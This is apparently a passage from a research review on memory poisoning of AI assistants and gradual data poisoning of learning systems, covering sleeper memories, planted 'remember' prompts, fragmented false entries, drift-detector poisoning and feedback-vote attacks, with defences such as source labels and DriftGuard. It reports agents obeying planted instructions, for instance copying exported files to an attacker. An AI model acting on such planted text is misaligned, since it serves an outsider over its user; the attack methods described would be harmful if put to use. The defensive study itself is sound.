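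A false fee table in the bank's document store could mislead every customer who asks about fees, but the attacker has to get it past whoever maintains the store. The attacker may not need to add much text. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which a few crafted records misdirected agents that search such stores.

A note in an agent's memory often affects only one customer, but the assistant writes these notes itself, so an attacker only has to get it to write a malicious one. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels for such writes. The attacker may even be an ordinary user. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* describes how to plant malicious records just by sending an agent queries and observing its replies.

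### Memory-writing instructions on real websites

Companies already use this technique for advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies using 50 different prompts to try to plant promotional notes in AI assistants' memories. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

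All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free tools make the buttons easy to add. Several of the prompts promoted health or financial sites, where a biased recommendation could do serious harm. An assistant that treats a whole website as reliable may also rely on comments strangers posted there.

Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, but doesn't report how often the assistants saved these notes. It advises users to check where such links lead and to review their assistant's stored memories. Administrators can search email and chat messages for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

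### Sleeper memories

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies sleeper memories, false notes that have no effect until a relevant subject comes up. The attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read. For example, hidden text in the document might make the assistant record in its memory that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain address. When the user exports a file weeks later, the assistant sends a copy to the attacker.

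The researchers tested six models on 700 combinations of a document and a false note. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. To find hidden text that worked across many documents, they had one language model propose wordings and another explain why some of them failed. The table shows results for assistants that decide what to save.

| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a note meant to cause an action | Acted on such a note when retrieved for a related task |
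|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

A separate model that chose which notes to retrieve selected the action notes for 94% to 98% of related tasks but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. With all the stages combined, false preferences and beliefs affected 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations, depending on the model. Action notes succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0% of related tasks. Neither type succeeded more than 5% of the time on unrelated subjects.

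Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three live chat products. ChatGPT and Claude both saved 24 of the false notes, and Kimi saved 22. The attacks had already worked in the main experiment, so the results confirm that real products are vulnerable but don't give a general success rate.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest to attack in the main experiment, mostly because it rarely saved the notes meant to cause actions. It did much worse when *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested it in OpenClaw, an agent that operates a computer and keeps its notes in text files, which it reloads at the start of each session. Planted claims that looked like routine workplace updates, such as a new address to copy on emails, succeeded in later sessions between 53% and 100% of the time, depending on the scenario. A model that rejects one style of attack may therefore accept another.

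Telling the assistant not to save notes from outside documents did little to protect some models. GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of the false preferences and beliefs. Pulipaka and colleagues reduced this to zero with a more elaborate instruction, which they refined automatically against attacks. But when they adapted the attack to the new instruction, its success rate against Kimi rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

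### Five memory systems compared

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) looked at how much depends on the memory system. Their agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, worked through series of 3 to 35 separate tasks in office work, travel, banking or Slack. During the first task, it read an instruction that the attacker had planted in the result of a tool call, and the attacker did nothing after that.

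The first four columns show results for instructions that the researchers had refined for each memory system. The last column shows results from a harder test, in which the agent switched between the four settings and its memory already held about 48 harmless conversations.

| Memory system | Saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed in later tasks | Series with at least one obeyed | Same, after a long harmless history |
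|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% | 45% |

Graphiti saved the instruction every time but seldom retrieved it, because it returns short facts about how things are related rather than full records of past sessions. In one run, it stored the instruction word for word, but the facts it returned did not include the instruction. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts before saving them, which probably filtered out some of the planted text.

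Letta gives the agent the same core memory in every session, so an instruction planted there continued to influence the agent across dozens of tasks. Attempts to plant one rarely succeeded when the memory already held a long history. A test that starts with an empty memory can therefore exaggerate the danger to an assistant that someone has used for months.

Planted instructions also spread, because the memory system saved a record of each task the agent finished, and that record could repeat the instruction. In the same-setting tests, 37% to 63% of the later tasks that retrieved planted material drew at least partly on such copies, so deleting the original entry may not end the attack.

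### One planted entry or several fragments

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares a single false record with several that mislead only in combination. In the single-record case, an attacker tells a company's assistant that the company's production system has moved to a new address, which belongs to the attacker. A check run when the record is saved can detect that it contradicts the assistant's existing information.

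In the split version, the attacker remarks on three separate occasions that the company has two deployment environments, that the newer one is faster, and that it has a certain address. None of these remarks needs to contradict anything in memory. Later, when an employee asks the assistant to deploy a program to the fastest environment, the assistant retrieves all three remarks and sends the program to the attacker.

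A checker that looks at one entry at a time catches the single record more easily because the whole false claim is in front of it. To stop the fragments, it would have to reject ordinary-looking facts, and the memory would become much less useful. Gao and colleagues measure how far two entries depend on each other by removing them from what the model reads:

interaction = effect of removing A + effect of removing B − effect of removing both

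Suppose an answer is wrong only when entries A and B are both present, and a corrected answer scores 1. Removing either entry or both corrects the answer, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If A alone causes the error, removing B has no effect, so the interaction is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

The tests covered 1,227 cases and ten models. Without a defence, the models gave the attacker's answer in 55% to 67% of cases. Checking entries as they were written to memory greatly reduced attacks that used a single explicit record, but often failed against fragments and against entries that matter only in a particular situation, such as an instruction about the month-end report.

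It is possible to detect the fragments. In the deployment example, one remark still contains the attacker's address, so a list of approved addresses would block the attack. A defender could also check combinations of entries, but 200 notes form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Checking entries when the assistant retrieves them takes much less computation, since four retrieved notes form only six pairs and four groups of three.

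*MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) looks for signs of coordination in the metadata of a batch of entries instead of judging the text of each one. This could expose an attacker who plants many entries through a few accounts, but it probably works less well against one who adds a few fragments over several months.

### Source labels

Defences for agents have been tested unevenly. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) found 660 pairings of an attack with a proposed safeguard in the literature, but only 278 came with a direct test.

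Labeling stored memories with their source has produced some of the more encouraging results. Without these labels, an agent may treat a claim from a stranger's email like an instruction from its user. Ma and colleagues planted a harmless writing rule in an agent's memory, and the agent followed it in 14 of 30 tasks although nobody had asked for it. The agent never followed the planted rule when the user gave a conflicting instruction.

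The ZoneClaw system saves outside claims, with their sources, in an untrusted part of memory that the processes that plan and carry out tasks can't read. A separate gatekeeper moves a claim into trusted memory only if existing trusted content supports it. No process both reads outside material and acts on the world. Across four models, this cut successful attacks from 372 to 6 out of 480, and the agents still completed 458 of the tasks.

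This protection also prevents the assistant from using true claims that no trusted source confirms. If a customer emails the bank a new postal address, for example, the assistant would need to verify it some other way. Another limitation is that the prototype separates the processes by controlling what text and tools each receives, without relying on the operating system to enforce the boundaries, so a flaw in the software that controls them could let an untrusted claim through.

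### Approval before saving

Another defence is to require approval before the agent saves anything. This defence is weak if the agent itself gives the approval. In *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), attempts to plant false knowledge in OpenClaw succeeded 87.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. A fixed policy on what the agent may save is more promising. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) combines such a policy with a second check at retrieval and reports a large drop in successful attacks while keeping the agent useful.

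A person would probably reject a note to copy all invoices to a strange address but might well approve one saying that the newer environment is faster, so human approval has the same weakness as other checks on single entries. In some products, a separate program writes the notes after the conversation, when the user may no longer be there to approve them. The program could hold new notes in a queue until the user reviews them.

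### How DriftGuard judges a retrieved memory

DriftGuard works later, when the agent has retrieved some memories but hasn't yet acted. It estimates whether each memory would change what the agent does. Pan and colleagues created training examples for it as follows:

1. Save the agent's state just before an action.
2. Continue from that point twice, once with the original memory and once with a version from which a language model has removed any suspicious instruction.
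3. Record whether the next action changed, whether an attack or a rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded.
4. Run the comparison three times and keep the majority result for each of these four outcomes.

A model with seven billion weights then learned to predict the four outcomes from information available before the action. In use, DriftGuard takes the highest of the four probabilities:

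risk = max(p_action, p_attack, p_violation, p_task)

If the risk reaches a threshold, a language model rewrites the memory before the agent reads it. This adds an average of 1.52 seconds per task. Rerunning the task for every memory would take about 20 times as long.

On one set of tasks, DriftGuard cut the success rate of sleeper memories from 77.4% to 3.3%, and the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 11.5% to 56.1%. With DriftGuard, between 3.3% and 6.2% of attacks still succeeded across three kinds of attack and three sets of tasks.

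DriftGuard is less effective at identifying which memories are harmful. In the hardest detection test, about 4% of retrieved memories were harmful. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless memories, DriftGuard found 55% of the harmful ones. In 1,000 retrieved memories, that means about 23 correct alarms and 96 false ones. A false alarm does limited harm if the rewritten memory keeps its useful content, but rewriting accounts for most of the delay.

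Pan and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each set of tasks, ranging from 0.033 to 0.093. The bank would have to find its own threshold using examples of its assistant's work, and its results might not be as good.

DriftGuard acknowledges that its training, which changes one memory at a time, doesn't capture interactions between memories. Copies could be a particular problem. If two entries contain the same bad instruction, cleaning one doesn't change the agent's behavior because the other still works, so the training data may record both as harmless. If several fragments cause harm only in combination, cleaning any one should prevent the harm, but the rewriting model may find nothing suspicious to remove.

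### Removing planted entries

Operators first have to realise that the fault lies in the memory. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, warn that when an agent misbehaves, people tend to blame the model and retrain it. The retrained model will still read the same planted entry. Operators can check quickly by repeating the request with an empty memory and seeing whether the problem disappears.

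If a planted entry has led the agent to write others, the operator can restore a copy of the agent's memory from before the first bad entry, but this loses any genuine notes saved since then. To keep those notes, the operator has to find every entry derived from the planted one. That is much easier if the system recorded which memories the agent had read before it wrote each new entry.

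## How gradual poisoning moves a model that keeps learning

Gradual poisoning changes a model's weights through the update loop, whereas planted notes change its input. A model that adapts to real changes in its data can also adapt to false ones introduced by an attacker.

### Why models keep learning

A bank has to keep updating its fraud model because normal payments change. Prices rise, customers switch to instant payments, and a transfer that looked odd two years ago becomes ordinary. This is called concept drift, a real change over time in the data or in the relationship the model has learned. Without updates, the model would block more and more legitimate payments.

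*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) classifies drift by its speed. Sudden drift happens all at once, as when a sensor breaks. Incremental drift passes through intermediate stages, and in gradual drift the old and new patterns alternate until the old one disappears. Despite its name, gradual poisoning usually imitates incremental drift, because the attacker moves the data a little further each time.

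Adversarial drift is false data that an attacker injects to simulate a real change. Korycki and Krawczyk describe two forms. In the first, an attacker inserts separate corrupted records, which mainly disturb the model while it adapts to a real change. In the second, an attacker who knows the data well inserts records that form a consistent false pattern. Filters that look for outliers tend to miss these records, and the model may adapt to them even though nothing has really changed.

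Many systems use a drift detector, a program that compares recent data or errors with older ones and signals when the difference passes a threshold. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that existing detectors can't tell real drift from adversarial drift. Both produce a difference, and the detectors measure only its size.

### A detector that follows its data

Suppose a simple detector describes each payment by a single number x. It keeps a centre m, which starts at 0, and accepts any payment within a distance r = 1 of it. After each accepted payment, the centre moves 1% of the way towards it:

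new m = m + 0.01 × (x − m)

A payment at 4 is far outside the accepted range, so the detector rejects it and doesn't learn from it. The attacker therefore starts with a payment at 1, the edge of the range. The detector accepts it and moves its centre to 0.01, which makes 1.01 acceptable. The attacker then sends 1.01, 1.02 and so on. If no other payments arrive, each of the attacker's payments moves the centre by 0.01.

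| Attack payments so far | Centre | Highest value accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 200 | 2 | 3 |
| 300 | 3 | 4 |

After about 300 payments, the detector accepts the payment at 4. None of the earlier payments broke its rule, which only limits how far a payment can be from the current centre and lets the centre move any distance over time.

### When honest data pulls back

In practice, other customers also make payments. Suppose the attacker supplies a share v of them, always at the edge, and all the honest payments are at 0. An attack payment moves the centre up by 0.01, and an honest one moves it back by 0.01 × m. The average movement per payment is

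0.01 × [v − (1 − v) × m]

The centre stops rising when the two terms balance, which happens at

m = v / (1 − v)

| Attacker's share | Where the centre settles |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1 |
| More than 50% | It doesn't settle |

An attacker with a 5% share can continue for years and the detector will still reject anything much above 1.05, because honest payments pull the centre back harder the further it moves.

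If the attacker's share is above one half, the centre passes 1. The honest payments at 0 are then far enough away that the detector rejects them. It now learns only from the attacker's payments, so the centre keeps moving away from 0. With a share of 60%, the centre takes about 275 payments on average to pass 1 and about 330 more to reach 3. It wouldn't return by itself even if the attacker stopped, because the detector would keep rejecting the honest payments that could pull it back.

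Real honest payments are more spread out than those in the example, so the detector would start rejecting some of them well before the centre reached 1. In the example, the attacker also knows m exactly, can produce any value and pays nothing for each attempt. A real payment has many attributes, and the attacker controls only some of them. The formula also gives an average, so chance matters near the boundary. With a share of 45%, the centre should settle near 0.82, but a chance run of attack payments could still carry it past 1.

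The relevant share is the attacker's portion of the data used for a particular decision. A fraudster with one customer's stolen account makes a negligible fraction of the bank's payments, but could easily make most of that customer's payments in a given week. If the detector keeps a separate centre for each customer, the fraudster's share of the data for that centre may easily exceed one half.

### Kloft and Laskov's bounds

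Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved results of this kind for detectors that use many attributes at once. They assume the attacker knows the detector and its data but can only add new points. They measure the attacker's progress as D, the distance the centre has moved towards the target, in units of the radius.

If the detector bases its centre on a fixed number of points, n, and the attacker supplies every new one, then after i attack points

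D = i / n

The example above corresponds to n = 100, so D = 3 takes 300 points. A detector that never forgets is much harder to move, because each new point counts for less than the one before. Kloft and Laskov give a new proof of a 2006 result by Nelson and Joseph, under which the attacker needs at least

i = n × (e^D − 1)

This is about 1,900 points instead of 300 for D = 3, and about 14,700 instead of 500 for D = 5. But a detector that gives so little weight to new data also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

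They also asked whether it matters which old point the detector discards. In simulations, the attacker's progress was still proportional to the number of points when the detector discarded the old point most similar to the new one, a rule that seemed promising because it keeps the stored data varied. With many attributes, the centre moved even faster than under the simple rule in the example.

Limiting the attacker's share gives a much stronger guarantee. Kloft and Laskov proved that the average shift never exceeds v / (1 − v), so the attacker needs a share of at least

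v = D / (1 + D)

For the payment at 4, that would be 75%, although anything above one half was enough in the example. The figures differ because this version of the proof assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, however far the centre has moved, so the honest data keeps pulling the centre back.

Kloft and Laskov then dropped that assumption and added a limit on false alarms. If the detector would reject more than a fraction α of honest points, the operator treats this as a failed attack and returns to a safe state. The average shift then stays below

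[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

With a 5% share and α at 0.5%, the limit is 0.058, compared with 0.053 in the simpler version. The runaway can't happen, because it begins with the detector rejecting honest data.

They tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, with 20 real exploits as the attacker's targets. The exploits lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so they required much smaller shifts than the payment at 4. The theory predicted that the attacker would need to control at least 5.5% to 15.2% of traffic, depending on the exploit. Simulated attacks aimed at the most distant exploit failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, while those aimed at the nearest failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%.

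The close match suggests that the formula is useful in practice for this type of detector. It doesn't give a safe share for other models, such as a neural network trained on labelled transactions. Even for this detector, the safe share depended on how close the malicious requests already were to normal ones, because an attacker who needs only a slight shift can succeed with a small share.

### A quiet phase before a sudden failure

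The attacks described so far make steady progress towards their goal, so an operator who measures the right thing could see it. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, the attacker instead makes the model fragile through many small changes, which the paper calls the accumulative phase, and then breaks it with one update.

The method relies on how a single training step changes the loss, the measure of how wrong a model's answers are. For a small step,

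new test loss ≈ old test loss − β × (g_test · g_batch)

β is the learning rate, g_test is the gradient of the loss on a set of test examples, and g_batch is the gradient on the batch of data the model is about to learn from. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding up the results. Normally the gradients point in roughly the same direction, so the product is positive and learning from the batch also improves the test results. With a test loss of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.1 and a product of 1, the loss falls to 0.4. If the product were −20, the same step would raise the loss to 2.5.

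The attacker tries to bring about the second case. During the quiet phase, they choose changes to the incoming data that

minimise g_test · g_batch, subject to: test loss after the quiet phase ≤ original test loss + γ

Here g_batch belongs to the trigger batch, which later does the damage. The tolerance γ is how much loss of quality the attacker thinks the operator will overlook. In the quiet phase, the attacker alters each batch so that learning from it keeps the model's ordinary performance roughly where it was but makes the trigger batch more harmful. The trigger batch itself can be normal, unaltered data.

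The researchers tested this on a classifier of small colour photographs that had already received 20,000 normal updates. They simulated two kinds of learning. In online learning, the model learns from a stream of images, and the attacker changes the pixels slightly. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and send numerical updates, which the attacker alters directly.

| Attack | Accuracy before the last update | Accuracy after it |
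|---|---|---|
| Federated: one poisoned update, no preparation | 83.38% | 72.07% |
| Federated: quiet phase of 1,000 updates, then a normal batch | 82.09% | 27.66% |
| Online: one batch of altered images, no preparation | 83.38% | 80.52% |
| Online: quiet phase, then a batch of altered images | 81.16% | 70.13% |

The federated result is much more dramatic, but the attacker has much more power. Someone who can only alter images can affect the model only through the gradients those images produce, and the drop in one step was usually 3 to 12 percentage points. Some of the larger drops depended on changing one of the learner's training settings, which someone who only supplies data couldn't do. When the attacker could alter only a tenth of each batch, the drop was about 2 to 6 points.

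This attack combines gradual poisoning with a one-off attack. Hundreds of updates that each seem harmless prepare the attack, and then a single update causes nearly all the damage. An operator watching the federated model's accuracy would have seen it fall by little more than one percentage point before it collapsed. Stopping the updates then would be too late for a system that puts each one straight into service, but a bank that retrains every two weeks could test the new version before installing it.

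The trigger in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* is training data, unlike a backdoor's trigger. Once the model trains on that data, it gives worse answers to everyone.

To do this, the attacker needs the model's current weights, examples like those the operator tests with, and the trigger batch in advance. Federated learning provides some of this information, since the server sends the current model to participating devices. A bank's customers would normally have none of it.

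### Planning without knowing the future

An attacker who can alter only some of the data has to decide when to act. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies this decision for an attacker who knows the whole data stream in advance, including its order, and can change a limited number of examples. The learners were simple classifiers that updated once after each of 400 examples.

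The best time to poison the data stream depended on the attacker's goal. An attacker who cared only about the final model changed data mostly at the end of the stream, provided the learning rate was constant or fell slowly. To damage every intermediate model, it was better to start early, often making more changes later to keep the model from recovering. These attacks generally did more harm than flipping labels or using a method designed for a fixed dataset.

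Real attackers rarely know what other people will do next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, assume that the attacker sees each data point as it arrives, along with the current model, but not the points to come. They treat the attack as a control problem, like steering a vehicle through unpredictable wind. At each step the attacker pays

cost = λ × (distance of the model from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change to the data)

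λ sets how much the attacker cares about reaching the goal compared with keeping the changes small. The attacker wants the lowest total over time, with later costs counting slightly less than earlier ones. The best choice at any step depends on data that doesn't exist yet, so the attacker replans continually:

1. Use the data seen so far to estimate what future data will look like.
2. Invent a plausible future stream from that estimate and work out the best series of changes for it.
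3. Make only the first change.
4. Observe the next data point and the updated model, then plan again.

Zhang and colleagues first tried this on a program that sorts numbers into two groups and keeps a centre for each. The centres started at −2 and 2. Honest data would have moved them to −1 and 1, but the attacker wanted them at −3 and 3. Over 500 steps, an attacker who did nothing incurred a total penalty of 3,643. A greedy attacker, who minimised only the current step's penalty, did little better at 3,372. The planner's penalty was 1,265, less than 1% above the 1,256 incurred by an attacker who knew the entire future.

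The greedy attacker failed because a large change has an immediate downside and a benefit that comes only later. The planner made large changes early to move the centres quickly towards the goal, then held them there with small ones. On ten real datasets, the planner matched the all-knowing attacker on all seven where it planned 80 steps ahead, but did worse on the three where limited computing time allowed only 20.

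Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on what the attacker loses by having to estimate the data:

extra cost ≤ d × C × ε / (1 − d)²

C is the highest possible cost of one step, ε is the total error in the estimated probabilities, and each step counts d times as much as the one before it. The guarantee is weak at d = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, because the limit is then 9,900 × C × ε, while the total cost of any attack can't exceed 100 × C. The limit is therefore useful to the attacker only if ε is below about 1%. The experiments are better evidence that not knowing the future is only a minor obstacle.

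Two assumptions favour the attacker, however. The cost formula penalises large changes but doesn't include the chance of getting caught, and a few large changes at the start might set off an alarm. The honest data also came from a source that never changed. Wang and Chaudhuri assume the same, and Kloft and Laskov assume that the honest average stays constant. Drift in the honest data would make the attacker's forecasts less reliable, but it would also give the operator an innocent explanation for changes in the model.

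### How the learner's settings change the cost

Smaller learning steps slow the attack and the model's adaptation to real changes equally. If the detector in the example moved 0.1% of the way to each payment, the attacker would need 3,000 payments instead of 300. But if normal spending shifted, the centre would take about 690 payments to cover half the distance instead of 69. When the attacker has a limited share, the step size changes only how soon the centre settles, since v / (1 − v) doesn't depend on it.

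Lowering the learning rate over time protects a model only if its early data is clean. Wang and Chaudhuri found that learners whose rate fell quickly were the most vulnerable, because a few early examples largely determined the model and the attacker could choose to alter those. Shrinking steps do protect Kloft and Laskov's detector that never forgets, because their attacker arrives after it has learned from n honest points, when the largest steps are over. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest using an average of the model's recent versions, so that no single version depends heavily on a few examples, but they didn't test this.

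Updating in batches also forces the attacker to make more payments. Suppose the detector collects 100 payments, judges them all against the old centre, and only then learns from them one by one. The attacker can't extend the accepted range during the batch, so 100 payments at the old edge move the centre by 0.63 instead of 1. Reaching the payment at 4 takes five batches, or 500 payments. At one batch every two weeks, the attack takes ten weeks, and the operator can inspect the model before each update.

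A stricter filter has a similar effect. With r = 0.5, each attack payment moves the centre half as far and the centre has to get closer to the target, so the attack takes 700 payments. The detector would also reject more of the honest payments. Wang and Chaudhuri use a different filter, which forces every value into a fixed range. Their attacks still worked within that range, but a fixed range stops an attacker from extending the limits step by step. If the detector in the example never accepted anything above 2, its centre could never pass 2, and the payment at 4 would stay blocked. But the operator would have to raise the limit by hand if honest payments grew beyond it.

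Filters that look for a small minority of bad records can fail when an attacker controls everything the model sees for a while. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) makes this point about models that learn one task after another, where an attacker may have access to the data for just one task. Similarly, the quiet phase in the photograph experiments made up less than 5% of all the training data the model had received, but the attacker could alter every batch during that phase.

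How long the damage lasts depends partly on whether the attack continues. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attackers who poison a fixed number of tasks from those who keep poisoning tasks as the model learns. In the moving-centre example, if the attacker stops while the centre is still below 1, honest payments halve the remaining shift every 69 updates. An attacker who keeps supplying 20% of the payments can hold the centre near 0.25 indefinitely.

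Some models lose even this natural recovery because they keep a replay buffer, a store of past examples that is mixed into each new round of training to stop the model forgetting what it learned earlier. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that a corrupted example in this store affects every later update that uses it. An attacker may therefore need to get only one mislabelled record into the buffer.

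## What tests and incidents show about gradual poisoning

Researchers have tested gradual poisoning on network monitors, face recognition, industrial detectors and language models. Some systems failed after a handful of poisoned samples, while others never accepted the full-size attack. Most of the best-known real incidents instead involved a rapid flood of false data.

### Junk traffic on a research network

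In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a monitor for unusual traffic across an internet provider's main links. The monitor uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which the traffic data varies most. It treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of a measurement falls outside them.

The attacker wants to overwhelm a victim's service by sending a flood of traffic across the network. Beforehand, they add bursts of junk traffic along the route the flood will take. PCA then learns that traffic on this route varies a lot, so the flood stands out less.

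The researchers used traffic recordings from Abilene, a US research network. They trained the monitor on one week of traffic and simulated floods in the next. Without poisoning, the monitor missed 3.67% of the floods. An attacker who saw only the traffic on their own link raised this to 28% by adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised it to 38% by adding the same amount and to over 90% by adding about 30%.

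In the slow version, called "boiling frog" poisoning, the monitor retrained every week and discarded any measurements it had flagged. The attacker started with a little junk traffic and increased the load on the links by a fixed percentage each week. At 5% a week, the monitor missed half of the floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%.

An attacker who did all the poisoning in one week needed about 18% extra traffic to hide half of the floods. Three rises of 5% come to about 16%, so the slow attacker adds nearly as much without a large jump. At growth rates of 5% or less, the monitor threw out only about 5% of the junk traffic each week.

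However, the slow test used simulated traffic. Abilene's real traffic changed so much over six months that the monitor didn't work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. So Rubinstein and colleagues generated weeks of traffic that all followed the same underlying pattern. They considered this an easy case for the monitor, but it also gave the attacker a steadier background than a real network would.

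### Teaching a device a second face

Devices that recognise faces store a template, a set of measurements of the owner's face. Many update it automatically, because lighting, age and facial hair change how a face looks to the camera. Apple's Face ID, for example, can add a new sample after a successful unlock. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) showed how another person could exploit such updates to get their face accepted.

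The attacker has a photo of the owner and physical access to the device's camera, but can't edit the template or feed in digital images. The attacker disguises their face to pass as the owner, then presents a series of disguises, each closer to their real appearance. The system adds the accepted samples to the template until it also accepts the attacker without a disguise. The owner can still get in, so they have no obvious reason to record their face again.

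The attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts when the attacker knew the neural network that measured faces and the rules for updating the template. The success rate was about 15% when the attacker had to prepare on a different network.

The attack changes the template, not the neural network's weights. It needs so few samples because the template describes only one person. A fraudster with one customer's stolen account has a similar advantage.

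The attacker also has to avoid too many rejections. Face ID asks for a passcode after five failed attempts, and a run of failures might make the owner suspicious. Windows Hello requires a PIN or password before it updates a template, which should stop an attacker who knows neither.

### Two studies of one water plant

PCA may be an unusually easy target. In *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination*, contaminated training data harmed an autoencoder less than it harmed PCA. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on a plant's normal sensor readings reconstructs unusual readings badly, and a large error sets off an alarm.

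*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) and *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reached nearly opposite conclusions about such detectors. Both used recordings from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant in Singapore built for research. In a typical attack, someone falsifies a tank's water level so that the controller overfills or empties it. The detector periodically retrains on readings that didn't set off an alarm, so the attacker first sends milder false readings to make the planned attack look normal.

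| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Kravchik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, as recorded at the plant | Seven of the same ten, recreated from normal readings |
| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Complete | Complete |
| Signals the detector watched | Two, or four in some follow-up tests | Three or four |
| True readings during the attack | Unknown | Known |
| Attacks hidden at full size | None | All seven when the detector looked at two readings at a time, six when it looked at 10 to 30 |

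Kravchik and Shabtai could hide four of the ten attacks only by making them smaller, and one of those was then small enough to go undetected without any poisoning. Adding two related signals to the detector stopped three of the four, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the other. They suggested that the physical links between water level, flow and pump activity protect such detectors, because a false value for one conflicts with the rest.

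The later study casts doubt on part of that explanation. For two of the attacks, its detector monitored the same four signals that had stopped the poisoning in the earlier study, but this time the poisoning worked. Lowering the threshold didn't always help either. The attack that had failed at the halved threshold in the earlier study succeeded at that setting in the later one, after 11 poisoned samples, each a whole stretch of readings. The attacker's knowledge of the detector can't explain the different results, because the attacker had full knowledge of it in both studies.

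The attacks differed more. The plant's recordings contain the false readings but not what the sensor would otherwise have shown, so Kravchik and Shabtai had to work backwards from the attack to construct their poison. In the later study, the researchers knew the true values because they had made the attacks by altering normal readings. The later setup is probably closer to reality, since someone who controls a sensor can usually see what it measures.

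The later study also left out three attacks, two of which pushed a flow reading below its normal range by more than 20 times the width of that range. The attacks it recreated changed a reading by no more than the width of its normal range. Neither study tested these explanations separately, but the two studies together suggest that a well-informed attacker can hide a moderate change but will struggle to hide an extreme one.

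Even moderate changes could require a lot of poisoned data. In many tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues needed several times more poisoned data than the detector's original training set contained. They point out that a human operator may notice such a long attack, or normal drift may cancel its effect.

### A plant that reacts to the poison

Unlike a recording, a real plant responds to false readings. If a sensor reports too much flow, the controller closes a valve, which changes other readings and may set off the detector. The false readings can even shut the plant down before the attacker is ready.

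In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues tested gradual poisoning on a simulated chemical plant. Their attacker needed two extra models, one to predict how the other readings would respond and one to predict a shutdown. The attacker used the shutdown model to choose when to add poison safely and when to launch the final attack.

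With this preparation, all four planned attacks shut down the plant after 4 to 11 poisoned samples. The detector raised no alarm in three of them and raised one only just before the shutdown in the fourth. The plant's reactions didn't prevent the poisoning, but the attacker had to know a great deal about the plant to plan around them.

Knowing the type of detector also mattered. In tests on artificial signals, the researchers prepared poison for an autoencoder and used it on a different type of neural network. The poison reduced the second detector's error but did not hide the attack in any of the 70 settings they tried. An outsider who guesses the wrong type of detector may therefore fail to hide an attack.

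### Votes on a language model's replies

Some companies train language models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this, even though users can't write the replies they vote on. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false statement and downvotes the true one.

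The randomness matters because the training raises the probability of upvoted replies and lowers that of downvoted ones. The model has to make the false statement sometimes, so that there is something to upvote, but not always, because then an upvote would change the model very little. Such prompts can also steer newer models. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5 produced the attacker's text about 43% of the time.

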